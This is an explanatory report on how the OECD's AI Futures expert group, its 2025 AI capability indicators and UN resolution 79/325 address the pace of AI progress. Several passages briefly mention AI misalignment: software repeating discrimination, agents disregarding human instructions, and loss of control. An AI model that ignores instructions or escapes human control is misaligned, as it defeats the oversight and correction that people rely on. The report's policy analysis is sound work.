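The OECD warns that companies and countries racing to build AI may put speed ahead of safety, test too little and release harmful systems. A developer that delays a release for more testing loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never buy its product. So every developer might prefer a slower race but still refuse to slow down first.

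The undesirable futures that OECD staff built from the survey included a race to the bottom on safety and ethics that also prevents countries from agreeing on shared rules. The proposed remedy is cooperation on global safety standards, which such a race makes harder. Liability rules avoid part of this difficulty because developers who must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to test their systems whether or not they trust their rivals. Liability would be less effective against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

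A race between AI developers does not by itself show that AI is advancing rapidly, and neither does a series of product launches. To find out whether the race is making AI less safe, a government would need to know how long developers test their systems and what they do when a test goes badly.

#### Governments that cannot keep up

In June 2024, the expert group's members gave privacy law as their main example of outdated rules. Much of it was written when technology was simpler. The OECD (2024) reported that privacy law may not cover the aggregated data that developers use to build AI, even though such data can help to identify and profile people.

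That gap would remain even if AI stopped improving. Rapid progress adds another difficulty when the technology changes significantly before a government can revise its rules. At the first meeting, however, some members worried that governments tend to regulate too early and too fast because of hypothetical harms. Both concerns may be fair, since a government can act too late on privacy and too early on something else. To say which mistake was more likely for a particular risk, the members would have needed some estimate of how soon that risk would arrive.

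According to one member, governments cannot regulate AI without technical staff, money and authority; the legal power to impose penalties; enough international cooperation to stop activity from moving to countries with weaker rules; and political support. Most of these take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of rapid progress may then lack the means to respond.

Thresholds partly avoid the problem, because a rule that applies once an AI system reaches a certain level of capability or risk does not require anyone to predict the year when that will happen. According to the OECD (2025), the group heard preliminary results in November 2024 from a separate survey of 166 experts in the OECD's wider network and a public consultation with 45 participants. Respondents wanted several types of threshold, set by neither companies nor governments alone. They also pointed to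 the lack of reliable methods for estimating risks and assessing what models can do, and thresholds depend heavily on such methods.

#### Misaligned objectives

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what people intended. The OECD gives the example of software that is meant to pick out good job applicants but learns from past decisions and repeats their discrimination. The OECD adds that misalignment could be catastrophic as systems become more autonomous and more deeply embedded in societies and economies.

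The faster AI capabilities grow, the less time researchers have to learn how to specify a system's goals and check what it has learned. The paper proposes funding research on alignment, on explaining how AI systems work and on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Extra funding helps only if the research can keep up with AI capabilities, and some of that research can't start until the relevant systems exist.

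Members disagreed about how much attention safety should get. In September 2023, one wanted governments to put AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower safety questions, and said that the Global South had very different governance needs. Another accepted that governance was the final goal but thought safety work would help governments regulate. In a March 2025 discussion of AI agents, members raised the problem of systems disregarding human instructions and asked whether users or developers should be liable, according to the OECD (2025).

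### Artificial general intelligence and when it might arrive

The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), written before the group first met, acknowledged that views differed on how likely AGI was and when it might arrive, but claimed a broad consensus that governments should plan for the possibility and reduce its risks well in advance. These positions are compatible, because someone who thinks AGI is unlikely within 20 years can still support modest preparations, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

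The fullest debate took place on 25 June 2024. The OECD reported that several members wanted more work on AGI and that some called for a separate programme of scenarios. They asked what would happen if AGI arrived "by 2027 or sooner", as some experts and industry leaders had predicted. The group did not adopt that date or any other as its own forecast.

Members disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept, whether anyone could plausibly build it and by what route. If the concept is incoherent, no one can give a meaningful date for AGI, although people could still forecast whether AI will write software or run experiments unaided. If only the route is in doubt, a date is meaningful but very uncertain. It then depends largely on whether developers can reach AGI by making language models larger or will need new breakthroughs, a question the members also discussed.

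Others urged restraint, for several reasons:

- AGI already received too much attention, from people predicting doom and from people predicting utopia.
- Early reactions to generative AI may have overestimated what it could do.
- Large technology companies often drove the discussion in order to attract funding.
- Systems that fall short of AGI could still create tremendous challenges and opportunities.
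- The group should begin with the risks that had the best evidence behind them.

The funding point is a reason to check companies' forecasts carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. The fourth reason is more useful to governments because it lets them plan while the argument about AGI continues. One member suggested "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically but familiar faults remain. For example, language models might become far more capable and still make things up.

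The last item's rule of starting where the evidence is strongest is harder to defend for fast-moving technology. Evidence accumulates first for harms that have already happened, so a group that always follows the rule will tend to address new dangers late, though one that ignores it may spend its time on dangers that never appear.

In November 2024 Bengio and his colleague Benjamin Prud'homme presented a draft of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. They found that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI capabilities to advance at different speeds. If the same was true of the OECD group, members' ratings of those risks reflected their views on pace, but no one could later separate those views from the ratings.

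### A ranking of concerns is not a forecast

Members can agree on how important a risk is while disagreeing about its probability. In a hypothetical case, one member thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, while another gives it a 50% chance and expects 10 units. If each multiplies the two numbers, both get 5 and may give the risk the same importance. The OECD would then record perfect agreement, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Large variance is just as hard to interpret, because members may disagree about the harm, its probability or whether governments should be involved.

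The importance rating also had no timeframe, so a member who expected dangerous AI in 2026 and one who expected it in 2045 could both call it one of the most important issues for governments. Actionability had a suggested period of 10 to 20 years, but that is long for a question whose answer may depend on the next three years.

At the September 2023 meeting, members of the expert group told the OECD that the survey had focused more on AI's impact than on its speed. They argued that, of two technologies with the same eventual effect, societies can respond better to the one that develops gradually. The OECD replied that it would run forecasting exercises with more attention to timing.

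One such exercise was under way by June 2024, with the forecasting company Hypermind. The OECD planned to ask experts how likely the benefits and risks identified by the group were, and to compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records who need not know much about AI. Probabilities for dated events have an advantage over importance scores because they can later be checked against what happened.

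The ratings are also early. Members began answering in August 2023, before the faster trends that Epoch AI and METR find from 2024 onwards. Some members had suggested repeating the survey to see whether opinions changed. A second round with the same people would have shown whether they became more worried as AI improved, but not how fast they expected it to improve.

### The case for using it anyway

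Governments have to decide where to direct money and attention before they know how quickly AI will advance. A judgement that combines an outcome's size and probability is more useful to them than a probability alone, because an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more effort than a likely nuisance. The actionability rating also gives a rough idea of where that effort might achieve something.

Many of the ten policy actions are also worth taking at any plausible rate of AI progress. Clear liability rules benefit companies and their customers even if AI hardly improves, and disclosure about how developers test their models helps regulators whether progress is slow or fast. The group's discussions suggest that people with very different expectations about AI can agree on measures like these. In September 2023 its members seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm and that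 more controlled release of models might help.

The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that generative AI's advances in late 2022 surprised many people, although some researchers had anticipated them. A government that had planned only for what most people expected would have been unprepared, which is a good reason to prepare even without an agreed forecast.

The priorities are much less helpful on timing. A finance ministry can learn from them that preparing workers matters, but not whether to spend the money this year or over the next ten years. Retraining workers takes years, and the right programme for gradual automation could be useless if AI replaced whole occupations quickly. The OECD concedes that policymakers need to think more about futures in which highly advanced AI fundamentally changes wages and employment.

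The group addressed the question of pace more directly after the paper appeared. At the November 2024 meeting, members agreed that they were best suited to developing scenarios, and one stressed that they had to understand the technology before they could judge its effects. In March 2025, the co-chairs presented four possible levels of future capability: a plateau, an incremental advance, a substantial advance and a transformative one. Members noted that a plateau would probably mean a collapse in AI investment, and suggested limiting the exercise to frontier AI because its abilities might be easier to predict than its adoption or social effects.

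The proposal used 2035 as its target year. Members objected that AI could advance extremely quickly and that policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. They agreed that several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, would be useful to allow for uncertainty about the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues later chose 2030 for the OECD's published scenarios.

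## The OECD's AI capability indicators of 2025

On 3 June 2025, an OECD education and skills team published the OECD AI capability indicators after five years of work. The indicators rate how capable AI already is, whereas the Expert Group on AI Futures rated how much AI's possible effects mattered. The first ratings describe AI as of November 2024. They cover a much wider range of abilities than METR's or Epoch AI's measures, including social skills and the handling of physical objects, but they are too coarse to show how quickly AI is improving.

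### The nine scales

- **Language:** understanding and producing language, in speech and text and across many languages.
- **Social interaction:** reading social cues and responding to them appropriately.
- **Problem solving:** reasoning in several steps to analyse, predict and explain.
- **Creativity:** producing things that are valuable, new and surprising.
- **Metacognition and critical thinking:** judging one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know.
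- **Knowledge, learning and memory:** acquiring, storing and retrieving information.
- **Vision:** interpreting scenes under varied conditions.
- **Physical manipulation:** grasping, moving and assembling objects.
- **Robotic intelligence:** acting independently in real surroundings, which draws on all the other abilities.

According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them. The experts included computer scientists, psychologists and specialists in testing. The technical report contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the published set. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and has asked AI researchers and policymakers for corrections.

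### Why the OECD compares AI with people

Most officials learn little from benchmark scores. OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out that almost nobody can tell from this number what work the model could do. PISA is the set of tests that the OECD has given to 15-year-olds for 25 years. The OECD wanted something similar for AI, with results that a ministry could relate to jobs and schools.

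The OECD also argues that human abilities change very little, so a scale based on them should remain useful after AI has saturated one benchmark after another. There are also only a few basic abilities, whereas a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, many of which need several abilities.

Third, governments could use the indicators to check technology companies' claims about artificial general intelligence. The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible test of human-level general intelligence. It believes that even AI developers do not know how capable their systems are or how rapidly they are advancing.

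### What the levels mean and how experts assigned them

Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark qualitative differences, such as coping with an unfamiliar setting, and the authors ordered them by how difficult they are for AI.

The OECD gives two versions of the rule for placing AI on a scale. In the chapter on method, AI at a given level can do everything described up to that level, although a particular system may lack some of those abilities. In the overview of the ratings, the OECD requires only that a system reliably have most of the abilities described. The experts applied the looser version to language models, which might otherwise have dropped to level 2 for language.

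The evidence also varies widely between scales. Thousands of tests were available for language. For manipulation, Elena Messina found 11 suitable benchmark tasks but none that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the authors relied on examples and their own judgement.

The vision scale had some of the most systematic evidence, including a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of the sample was rated at level 2, three applications at level 4 and none at level 5. The evidence also included ratings of 32 component skills, based on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT, according to the OECD. ChatGPT's answers are weak evidence, since a language model's account of what AI can do comes largely from text written before its training ended.

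### The language scale, level by level

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro built the language scale from six dimensions: command of meaning and style, the forms of language a system handles (such as speech or text), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Each level describes all six together:

1. **Level 1:** The system matches keywords. It handles text in one language, follows rules that people wrote and has no knowledge of the world. Keyword-based web search is the example.
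2. **Level 2:** The system produces grammatical sentences, draws on a single body of text and can do basic problem solving. It works in the most widely documented languages, and improving it may require a major redesign. The authors put Apple's Siri at the low end of this level.
3. **Level 3:** The system reliably gets meanings right, draws on several bodies of text and shows some logic and social reasoning. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. A typical task is scoring essays. The authors put the language models behind ChatGPT here.
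4. **Level 4:** The system interprets context well and uses knowledge on the scale of the whole web to analyse complex subjects. It handles every form of language and a wide range of languages, including some with little written material. The authors name no system at this level.
5. **Level 5:** The system captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge, and can learn any language from a small amount of data. It keeps learning throughout its life. No system is here either.

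The experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but it reasoned poorly, stated false things as fact (hallucination) and could not learn from experience after training. A reader who sees only the rating of 3 can't tell which of the six dimensions were strong.

The sample tasks are a poor guide to the level. Dialogue is a typical task for level 4, yet ChatGPT, a conversational system, is at level 3. On the metacognition scale, a level 1 example is a robot working out whether it can cook vichyssoise for guests who can't have lactose, while a level 5 example is an assistant looking for a file with a name like "eclipse" and emailing it to someone called Jason. This order makes sense only because the scale measures how much self-assessment a task needs, not how difficult the cooking is.

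### The ratings for late 2024

| Scale | Level | Leading systems | What they lacked for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Robust reasoning, freedom from hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | A body and identity (GPT-4o); better social problem solving (AIBO) |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules and logic | Reliable handling of problems put in everyday language |
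| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Adapting its work to a changing context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Evaluating their own knowledge, using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | The most advanced vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects, learning from their own feedback |
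| Physical manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Working amid clutter and change |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people |

The OECD rates the best type of system in each field, so no single system had all nine ratings in the table. Language models such as ChatGPT were at level 1 for problem solving and level 2 for creativity, both below the table's ratings.

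The ratings fall in a narrow range partly because of how the OECD designed the levels. The lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper ones describe what remained, so current systems were bound to land near the middle. A rating of 3 therefore does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings, or with how it distributed abilities across the levels.

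### Doubts about the comparison

Several experts who wrote the scales question how well human abilities work as a measure of AI. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, who wrote the creativity scale, note that researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways, and suggest that machine creativity may ultimately need different dimensions. If they are right, a machine could become more creative in ways that their scale does not measure.

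Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen raise a different difficulty with assessing problem solving. Human experts rely heavily on tacit knowledge and on making sense of messy everyday situations, which tests for people and for AI often leave out. Tests for people can omit these abilities because nearly every candidate has some common sense. An AI system may lack it, so it may be less capable at work than a person with the same exam score.

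AI's social interaction is hard for people to judge because they tend to believe an AI system is responding to them socially even when it isn't. José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen add that genuine metacognition is hard to tell apart from useful shortcuts, in people as well as in AI. They tried to avoid this problem by defining the levels by what a task demands, without mentioning humans or AI.

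The human standard also differs between scales. For creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators, with writing a critically acclaimed bestselling autobiography given as an example. Level 5 for vision requires only ordinary human sight. The OECD admits that its scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or experts. This weakens the proposed test for general intelligence, since hardly any human would reach level 5 on all nine scales.

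These objections matter less for the comparison with jobs. An employer usually needs to know whether the work gets done, not whether the machine does it as a person would. Forbus and Kyllonen's point still matters, because much ordinary work depends on the tacit knowledge that tests omit.

### Revisions since publication

The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, to cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. It also planned a monthly survey of experts and a study of research that might lead to breakthroughs. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues still used the late-2024 ratings in their scenarios, although their analysis drew on information up to October 2025.

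Later that year the OECD (2026) published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the indicators to estimate how close AI is to having the abilities each occupation requires. AI comes closest in routine information processing and administrative work. The measure is intended to help governments think about the next five to ten years, so the age of the underlying ratings matters. The project page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* presents the measure and the indicators but lists no revised ratings.

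### What the indicators can show about speed

One set of ratings can't show how fast AI is advancing. A second set would show whether AI had moved up a level, but not how much it had improved, because the steps between levels are not equal. Experts had already found a few vision systems with limited level 4 abilities in 2024, so a modest gain in reliability might move vision from level 3 to level 4. Language models had only just reached level 3 and would need a much larger improvement to reach level 4.

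The levels don't line up across scales either. The OECD acknowledges that solutions to hallucination appear at different levels on different scales. Critical evaluation of knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale, while hallucination disappears only at level 5 on the knowledge scale. The same technical advance could therefore count as an early step on one scale and the last step on another, so an average of the nine ratings (2.4 in late 2024) would be a bad measure of overall progress.

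Large gains can also leave a rating unchanged. On the problem-solving scale, level 2 covers mathematical problems stated in the usual terms of the field, and level 3 requires a system to handle problems described in everyday language. A system could go from routine exercises to most Olympiad problems without leaving level 2. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which might barely affect its rating on this scale. Language models could also rise from level 1 to level 2 without changing the published rating, because symbolic AI was already at level 2.

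Because the indicators move in steps, they can miss progress that a continuous measure would show. In the scenarios paper's future where progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles before levelling off, yet all nine indicator ratings stay the same. METR's time horizon would record that doubling and the smaller gains within it. The indicators could reveal acceleration only after many rounds of ratings, if at all.

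Infrequent updates make this worse. Fifteen months passed between the date of the ratings and the paper by Hobbs and colleagues that reused them. If time horizons doubled every four to seven months, the range the UN Panel later gave, they would have grown by a factor of four to 13 in that period.

The indicators are more useful for identifying where progress is missing. A time horizon measured mainly on software tasks does not show whether a robot can unload a dishwasher, which the OECD gives as a typical level 4 manipulation task. A government planning for care work or construction also needs that information, and a rise from level 2 to level 4 in manipulation would matter to it even if nobody knew how large each step was.

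## The 2025 mandate of the UN scientific panel on AI

Governments adopted the Panel's four-page terms of reference on 26 August 2025 as UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution contains no findings about AI. It matters to the question of speed because it determines what the Panel reports on, how often it reports and who its members are. Governments did not ask the Panel to assess the pace of progress. Early drafts came close to doing so, but negotiators removed the wording.

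### From the Global Digital Compact to a first draft

The commitment to create a panel comes from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), governments used the Compact to take up the Advisory Body's recommendations for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. They had probably agreed on most of the text before they saw the final recommendations, since the Advisory Body released its report only three days before the Compact's adoption.

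The details required a separate negotiation. The President of the General Assembly asked the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead it, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, consulted governments twice and outside organisations once, then set out their first ideas in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February.

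The paper begins with the "rapid advancement of artificial intelligence". Under its proposals, the Panel would regularly assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks. It would also look ahead to future directions and give early warnings on "rapidly evolving AI technologies". The Panel would need a view on how fast AI could advance, because judging whether a warning is early requires some idea of when the danger will arrive.

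It is less clear whether the Compact itself required assessments of capability. The ambassadors mentioned capability when they summarised the Compact in their introduction, but not in the first clause of the proposed mandate, which otherwise nearly matches that summary. They also cautioned that the paper did not necessarily contain language for a resolution.

### How the wording on speed disappeared

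The ambassadors issued a zero draft, the UN's term for the first full text, on 19 March. Governments went through it five times by 12 May, according to the timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, reproduced the zero draft clause by clause in its comments (ICC (2025) also proposed its own wording). CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the next version. The wording changed as follows:

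| Text | Date in 2025 | What the Panel would assess | Wording on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper | 28 February | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts, risks | Horizon scanning and early warnings |
| Zero draft | 19 March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Outputs that "address rapid advancements in the field" |
| First revision | 15 May | Opportunities, risks, impacts | "Timely and responsive" assessments |
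| Second revision | 4 June | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None |
| Resolution | 26 August | Opportunities, risks, impacts | None |

The drafts do not show who asked for these cuts. The ICC did not, since its proposed rewrite kept both "capabilities" and the phrase about rapid advancements. Negotiators may have gone back to the Compact's list of impacts, risks and opportunities because each additional word gave someone a reason to object.

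The Panel can still study capabilities, because no one can assess the risks of AI without knowing what it can do. Its first report covers "advances & trajectories", as the UN (2026) noted at the launch. But the resolution does not require the Panel to cover these every year. A future report could contain no trend lines and still meet the terms of reference, and a government that disliked a forecast could argue that the Panel had exceeded its mandate. Governments do hold the Panel to the text. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's statement to the Assembly in June 2026, Parvathaneni (2026) wanted the work to remain "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States".

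The wording on development grew while the wording on speed shrank. In the second revision, the UN (2025) listed "capacity gaps" among the topics for the Global Dialogue without elaborating. In the third revision, twenty days later, the UN (2025) expanded this into a commitment to help developing countries obtain AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. It also added a paragraph connecting the Panel's work to capacity-building across the UN system. Both additions remained in the resolution, the second with some changes.

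### Who chooses the experts

Negotiators rewrote the selection rules in almost every draft. They wanted experts independent enough for their findings to be credible, but they also wanted governments from every region to have some influence in the process.

CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a two-tier structure in the zero draft. An Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, would oversee everything the Panel published, and an Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, would contribute. The ICC liked the smaller committee because it could move fast enough to keep up with innovation, but the arrangement gave the final say to people whom governments had not elected.

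In the first revision, the ambassadors replaced the two tiers with a single panel of 40. A separate appointment committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of that committee, and a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would elect the other half from government nominees. The plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss and comment on the Panel's work.

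The second revision no longer included the appointment committee or the plenary. The Secretary-General would now recommend a list of 40 people, and the Assembly would appoint them. Candidates would be encouraged but not required to disclose conflicts of interest. Two weeks later, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) raised serious concerns about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective, though the organisation credited the first revision with important improvements.

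The third revision made disclosure compulsory and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth, which the UN (2025) published on 17 July, applied the cap to members' affiliation instead and dropped the reference to nominations by governments. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed this version under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before the deadline. They set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day.

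The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) links to a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one government presumably objected to an earlier draft. The adopted text allows at most two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation. Governments can nominate candidates but can't appoint them. The Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration" but controls the list, which the Assembly then decides whether to accept.

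### The mandate clause by clause

Under the first paragraph of the resolution, the Panel is to produce "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise and analyse existing research. The paragraph does not provide for experiments or tests of AI systems. The Panel therefore depends on outside groups such as METR for any figure on how fast AI is advancing. If their tests can't measure the latest models reliably, the Panel can report the problem but has no mandate to build a better test.

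The Panel must publish one annual summary report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Taken literally, this wording could mean that the briefs are part of the annual report. The Panel interprets it more broadly and plans to issue briefs as AI evolves. The difference matters because AI can change a great deal between annual reports.

The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel does not recommend laws. This requirement gives governments with very different views on regulation a reason to accept the same evidence, although the choice of evidence can still favour one policy.

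The 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General must consider candidates' expertise, the mix of disciplines, geography, gender and the technological development of their countries. UN employees may not join, but anyone else may if they disclose their financial, professional and personal interests before appointment and keep the disclosures up to date. The resolution does not say which conflicts disqualify a candidate, so employees of AI companies may serve. These employees know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have the most to gain from how governments respond.

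The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. They did so on 19 June 2026, as a UN (2026) transcript records. Governments have no vote on the findings, so the Panel can publish an estimate of the pace of AI progress that some of them dislike. This would be much harder if diplomats had to approve the text.

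The co-chairs then present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts no more than two days a year. The purpose of the Dialogue reflects a development framing: discussions should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. The resolution lists seven areas:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
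- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The resolution does not mention the pace of progress, future systems more advanced than today's, artificial general intelligence or loss of control. The closest phrase is "robust human oversight", which is on the Dialogue's agenda, not the Panel's, and applies as well to an official reviewing a benefits decision as to engineers trying to stop an AI agent that ignores instructions. A government could raise loss of control under the first or sixth area, but it could not cite a sentence in which other governments had agreed that the subject was important.

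#### The military exclusion

The activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain". This exclusion became stricter during the negotiations. The second revision applied it only to the Compact, the third to the resolution, and the fourth to everything the two bodies do.

Russia's representative welcomed the strict limit at the adoption and said that other forums, such as the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, already dealt with the most relevant military questions. There is a case for avoiding duplication, but the exclusion removes a subject that worried most of the experts in the Advisory Body's poll. The Panel would also have to explain the pace of progress without examining military demand, which may push governments to fund faster development.

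The resolution doesn't define the boundary between civilian and military AI. A general-purpose model that finds security flaws in software is useful to both a bank and an army, and the resolution doesn't specify whether the Panel may assess such a model as a civilian product while ignoring its military uses.

#### Money and review

Governments gave the Panel no budget of its own. They asked the Secretary-General to find staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly. At the adoption, a UN official estimated that part of the new work would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, and the official could not estimate the cost of meetings because their format was still undecided. Donors have since filled some of the gap. Fudan University lists Germany,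 Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, as supporters of the first report.

The mandate may also change before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the mandate when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

### The Advisory Body's proposal compared with the resolution

Governments kept the basic design the Advisory Body had proposed, an independent panel that explains existing research, but cut most of the parts that would have required it to monitor the technology continuously.

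| Advisory Body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 experts | 40 experts | Kept |
| Gathers and explains research | Synthesises and analyses existing research | Kept |
| Annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Annual summary report on opportunities, risks and impacts | Capabilities and uncertainties dropped |
| Statement of where scientists agree on technology trends | Nothing | Dropped |
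| Quarterly digests on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | Thematic briefs if the Panel wants them | Weakened |
| Ad hoc reports on new risks and gaps in governance | Thematic briefs if the Panel wants them | Weakened |
| Research on thresholds for creating an international agency | Nothing | Dropped |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days | Weakened |

For anyone interested in the speed of AI progress, the most important loss is the statement in the fourth row, on where scientists agree about trends. It would have shown governments each year whether experts thought progress was steady, slowing or accelerating, and readers could have compared one year's judgement with the next. The Panel is still free to publish such a statement.

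Dropping the quarterly digests may have helped the panel, whose 40 members are part-time volunteers. Four reports a year on the Sustainable Development Goals would have taken up much of their time, which the resolution lets them spend on whatever they consider most urgent. The research on thresholds had only been a suggestion.

### What governments wanted

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this consensus as a sign of broad international support. But consensus at the UN requires only that nobody insist on a vote, and several governments used the meeting to explain what they disliked. Their statements are in the UN's *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript.

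The Group of 77 and China is the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), Iraq's delegation called capacity-building the first of the bloc's "core priorities". The bloc had also sought a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome from the Dialogue and a strong role for governments in both the Dialogue and the panel. It worried that AI would widen existing technological divides.

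Iran complained that the others had largely disregarded these demands. The complaint has some basis, but the bloc obtained part of each of the four things Iran listed:

- It had wanted a plenary body to engage with the Panel. The Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year instead.
- It had wanted states to have a central role in nominations. The Secretary-General must consider their nominees.
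- It had wanted the Dialogue to produce a negotiated outcome every two years. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations on "common understandings".
- It had wanted fellowships for people from developing countries. The resolution encourages donors to pay for their travel.

China supported the bloc and wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. Its representative asked for AI development that was safe, reliable, fair and "under control", the closest any speaker came to mentioning loss of control over AI. China also promoted its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. A month later, China's deputy foreign minister welcomed both UN bodies as important platforms for cooperation (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

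The European Union's priorities were a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said that the negotiations had been "tougher than expected" and that the bloc was not entirely satisfied. The United Kingdom also emphasised independence. It insisted that the cap of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat, and regretted that nobody could say what the bodies would cost.

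The United States joined the consensus with large reservations. Its representative said the country would do all it could to "accelerate AI innovation" and warned that broad regulation stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. The United States described the Panel as non-binding, saw no need for the Dialogue to agree on common understandings, and dissociated itself from the references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution.

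The disputed clause on common understandings had already become much weaker. The third revision would have led to a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the fourth to a negotiated declaration. The final text requires only consultations on priority areas before the review of the Compact.

Of the nine speakers on the resolution, only Costa Rica's ambassador, speaking for the two co-facilitators, mentioned how fast AI is advancing, and she did so to explain why AI affects every country. The others argued about who would benefit from AI, who would sit on the Panel and how much authority the UN should have. This doesn't show that they all expected slow progress, since the meeting was about a text they had already negotiated. But no government said it regretted the loss of the early-warning role.

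### The appointment of the members

The Secretary-General sent his list of 40 names to the Assembly in early 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote, which took place on 12 February. The UN (2026) reported 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the 193 member states had no recorded position.

The American position had hardened since August. The representative expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel as constituted and called both bodies a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. In the US view, the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

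As a description of the Panel, the objection is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which doesn't let members even recommend regulations. It makes more sense as a worry that governments, once they accept a shared body of evidence, may use it to negotiate shared rules. The clause on common understandings gives them an opportunity to try.

In reply, supporters mostly defended the need for a global body. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated that developing countries must help shape AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries interdependent in ways no state can govern alone, and quoted its prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." According to the AP, Guterres called the appointment a foundational step and said the Panel would supply independent science "in a world where AI is racing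 ahead".

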